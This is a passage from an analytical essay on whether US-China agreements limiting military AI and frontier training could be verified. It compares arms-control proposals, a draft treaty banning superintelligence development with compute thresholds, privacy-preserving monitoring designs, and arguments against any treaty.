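These precedents show that companies will accept regulation when they profit from it. But the precedents all concern physical goods, and none required companies to make a product's military version recognisable to a rival power.

A dispute in March 2026 complicates the argument. The Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and restricted the use of its technology in military contracts. Fudan University, citing Reuters, traces the decision to Anthropic's limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute confirms that governments can use access to military contracts to pressure AI companies, but here the government pressured a company that wanted more restrictions. The Pentagon might still accept markers it had helped design, since a marker restricts an army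 less than a ban on certain uses does.

### The assumptions in late 2026

The cartel depends on rough parity between the United States and China. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe explain that a secret lead must be short and its advantages limited, or the temptation to cheat would be too strong for any agreement. In particular, reaching AGI first must not let a state eliminate its rivals.

Recent reports mostly support the assumption of parity. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, September 2026) quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) warned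 that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These estimates may be consistent, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. Whether nine months is short enough for a cartel depends on what the leader could do in that time, and Vaynman and Volpe give no figure.

They also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their progress. Journalists are able to compare the two countries, which supports this assumption, but their comparisons miss any model that a company or an army keeps secret. Vaynman and Volpe recognise that visible commercial progress could also provide cover for military work.

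Parity may also create a problem by giving the cartel too many members. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the United States has three leading companies and China has dozens of strong ones. Beijing might be able to commit them all, but the cartel would then depend more on the Chinese government's control over its companies than on their commercial incentives.

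### Missing markers and outsiders

A state can cheat by leaving the marker off. A battleship is no longer a battleship without its guns and armour, but military software works just as well without a watermark. An unmarked system could therefore be civilian or a violation. To find out, inspectors would have to examine systems that their owners call civilian, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse that access.

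Markers would still have some value. If every military system had to carry one, an unmarked system in a captured drone would be a violation regardless of what its designers intended, and honest states could show which of their systems were military. Some markers also have military advantages. An army has good reason to keep its AI off civilian networks even without a treaty, so it would lose something by cheating. Vaynman and Volpe think separate networks and hardware could produce signs that outsiders can detect. A watermark, by contrast, is visible only to someone who can already examine the software.

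The audits raise the disclosure problem again. Markers might make AI more distinguishable, but they would not make it less integrated. According to the same footnote, the cartel's rules must not reveal corporate information that could harm the participants. Vaynman and Volpe don't explain how auditors could monitor the places where military AI is developed and still meet this condition.

States outside the cartel are a harder problem, because a state that can download a model has little need for the cartel's permission. Russia's military depends on openly released civilian models from other countries, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank report on military automation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had power over India because it controlled goods that were hard to obtain elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe say that the United States could not set the rules alone because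 AI lacks such choke points, but that seems to count against their cartel as well.

### An earlier proposal

Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) had already applied the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated the distinguishability of each part of an AI system as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software, and high for the hardware that a model controls. Separate ratings are more useful than a single score because they identify where an agreement might work.

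Hickey therefore preferred limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. Governments could restrict how armed forces combine AI with missiles or autonomous weapons, whose hardware is already distinctive, whereas a cartel would have to create most of the distinctions between military and civilian AI artificially. Hickey also considered models that "identify themselves" but recognized that a state can fake a digital identity.

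Hickey also proposed a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test one another's models for dangerous abilities. A test can show what a model does without revealing how its developers built it, so it should do less damage than inspecting the code. But Hickey acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using, since its owner could easily change the software. States might also hide the most important results, such as a model's ability to track mobile nuclear launchers.

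Hickey judged in 2024 that armed forces had made very limited use of foundation models, and that civilian progress therefore did not yet add much military power. That part of the analysis is now dated. By 2026, cep reported that AI systems such as language models were part of active military operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

Hickey thought computing power was the most promising of an AI model's inputs to monitor. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors might detect it, but they would not reveal whether the finished model was meant for military or civilian use.

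## Could limits on frontier AI training be verified?

Many proposed AI agreements would limit the largest training runs (the computations that produce a new model), regardless of who runs them or why. Inspectors would have to tell permitted activity from prohibited, rather than military AI from civilian. An army and a company that trained the same oversized model would both be violating the agreement.

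Inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they did so with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can yet recognise a harmful AI system in advance. A limit on training partly avoids this problem, because inspectors would measure how much computing a run used rather than predict what the model could do.

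### The case for a narrow ban

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general will probably fail. But they use the same two properties to argue that governments could verify a ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. An ASI project would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips, so rivals could distinguish it from most civilian AI work. Nobody has built ASI, so no army or industry depends on it yet. The danger would also be great enough for states to accept losing some secrets.

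A large data centre is easy to find, but its size doesn't reveal what the chips are doing, because companies also build huge data centres for commercial models. Katzke and Futerman say that watching construction by satellite creates no trade-off, since rivals can see the site anyway. That is true of the building, but to learn whether the chips inside are training a banned model, a rival needs some information about what they are running. Katzke and Futerman also warn in a footnote that a ban would become harder to verify if developers learned to spread ASI training over many sites, or if better algorithms made much smaller runs sufficient.

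Katzke and Futerman's claim about integration looks weaker. Integration matters in Vaynman and Volpe's theory because it determines what inspectors see by accident. A country that keeps the ban has no ASI project to inspect, so inspectors would spend their time in ordinary data centres, confirming that nothing forbidden was happening. Those data centres are already part of the economy, and some do military work, so it makes more sense to score their integration than that of ASI. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping ASI training clusters separate from the chips that run military AI. A country with no ASI clusters would have to keep every large cluster open to inspection separate from those chips, which would protect its military secrets but not its companies' secrets.

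Katzke and Futerman make the argument from danger more precise. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). The state should hold back whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 per cent, so even poor verification would be enough.

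That result depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would need 50 per cent confidence in its rival, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples implies a much stricter standard. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of any ASI it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. To change its mind, verification would have to cut the second figure below 10 per cent, which means more than 90 per cent confidence in China's restraint. Katzke and Futerman add that racing could also start a war or destroy democracy at home. Those risks would lower the standard only for a government that believed in them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*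 (2023) judged that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible text for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

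| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would start slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In the data that AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University, analysed to plan inspections for an AI treaty, the most common arrangement is for the parties to inspect each other directly.

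To enforce these limits, governments would track compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them.

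They chose 16 chips to match the training limits. Running efficiently, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips would reach 10²⁴ in about three hours. Exceeding that limit would not be a catastrophe, since between 50 and 100 existing models had already done so by mid-2025, but occasional visits would be useless for catching such short runs. The draft therefore requires continuous checks at declared sites, which might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeats of declared computations to see whether the results match.

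The draft gets a mixed score on distinguishability. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A foreign government would depend on the host country's police to find clusters near the legal limit of 16.

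Inside a declared site, the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one, and an operator can switch between the two with software. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, the two uses have low distinguishability. The draft tries to make them easier to tell apart by changing the hardware. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can restrict a site to permitted work. This seems a better marker than the watermarks in Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel, because an inspector can check a cable without examining anyone's software.

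Integration is high, because the declared sites would include nearly all of a country's large AI data centres. For each monitored run, developers would have to let inspectors see all the training code and data, but not take copies away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. For military and intelligence sites, they propose more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Vaynman and Volpe expect negotiators to treat widely used technologies this way. This arrangement also gives a government that wants to cheat a reason to do so at a military site.

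The draft therefore belongs in or near the dead zone. Its designers are counting on fear of extinction to make the benefit of restraint large enough to outweigh the damage from inspections, which is how a dead-zone agreement can succeed in the toy calculation. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025.

### Limits that shrink each year

Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if every chip were accounted for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could then train it in about a week.

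To prevent this, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The ban on research is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and some code, so satellites and chip registers would do little to help find it. Auditors inside a research group would also learn about its permitted projects. The limits on chips and the ban on research depend on each other, so the whole treaty can't be much easier to verify than the research ban. This would be less of a problem for an agreement that lasted only a short time, because algorithms would have less time to improve.

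### When monitoring becomes spying

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get warning of what the other was doing. This might appeal to governments that fear surprise but don't expect a small lead to become permanent.

Even checking a declared training run would expose a great deal. Monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Because one cluster can serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and military programmes, the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

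Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and argues that new tools could let governments and companies show that they are following rules on AI while keeping their secrets. Daley agrees that remote sensors and automated analysis can replace some intrusive visits. But software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find other information. Even a series of reports containing only the word "compliant" may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and hiring, the reports could suggest when its next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so a government has to guess what its disclosures will reveal to systems that don't exist yet.

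Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley cites the debate over a complete nuclear test ban as a precedent. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed the technique would work well and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

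The superpowers escaped a cycle like this in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the test ban treaty. An AI agreement might likewise survive by covering only the training runs that are easiest to detect, though it would then miss whatever developers could achieve with smaller runs.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main remedy is filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if it can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and if the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other things they see would not qualify. Daley builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over collected information by making it a design requirement for the whole agreement.

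Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks this demonstrates the method but doesn't establish that a whole inspection system could resist a hostile state. No filter can stop a rival from combining what it learns through the treaty with what its spies already know.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) shows what a filter might look like. A developer wants to prove something about its software without showing anyone the code. An audit program examines the code inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed record of which program ran. The outside checker receives the verdict, the audit's settings and a set of digital fingerprints. If the developer substitutes different code, the fingerprints no longer match.

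The method fails if someone breaks the security of the chip, or if the audit tools are malicious. Both weaknesses are more serious between rival states than between a company and its regulator. American firms design most AI chips, so China would have to trust that an American chip had no hidden flaws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that using sealed environments to verify work on AI chips still requires research and development.

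Other designs try to do without trusted chips. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could add quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would record what the machines were doing, and a controlled environment would analyse the recordings and release only a limited report. The design uses repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to guard against cheating by either side. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would replace the repeated computation if they become practical.

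A simpler approach is to collect less information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that recognises AI training from chips' operating data. An inspector using it might not need to see a company's code, but the data could still reveal when and how often the company trained its models.

Time is another problem. Scher and colleagues expect that remote monitoring secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and that inspectors would need physical access until then. Daley wants scientists from both countries to start testing equipment together before negotiations begin. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed methods for detecting nuclear tests before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban. That process took two decades, which Daley says is too long for AI.

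Verification also has to catch violations in time to stop them. Daley points out that an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after its owner has finished and copied the model can report the violation but can't prevent it. He therefore wants checks during training and penalties agreed in advance.

### The case against any treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think negotiations would be worse than useless. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also say China is behind in models and chips, so a slowdown would help it catch up. They want the United States to keep chips, software and expertise away from its adversaries and to develop AI as fast as possible.

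Better inspections would not easily answer the point about China's position. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, and Daley accepts that a leading country that expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to join. Katzke and Futerman's reply depends on persuading the leading country that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical case is weaker. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. That was a failure of enforcement that better detection would not have fixed.

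They also call verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. According to their footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim. Their example is a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a fraudulent email campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, leaving an inspector nothing to count. This is a good argument against policing the use of finished models, but a much weaker one against limiting training, because inspectors would count chips and operations and could ignore what the model was for.

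A limit on training would not restrict models that are already finished. Dodge and Hochberg mention Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers by April 2026. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much by themselves. They warned that this would become less true the longer governments waited, and that monitoring what finished models do would be more invasive than monitoring training and might prove impossible.

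Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence on chips is that existing controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme that allegedly disguised where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks are a problem for both Scher and colleagues' chip register and the embargo Dodge and Hochberg prefer, since both depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them. An embargo can still work with more leakage than a ban on ASI, because it only has to slow a rival down, while the ban fails if one hidden project succeeds. However, a treaty could give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which an embargo can't.
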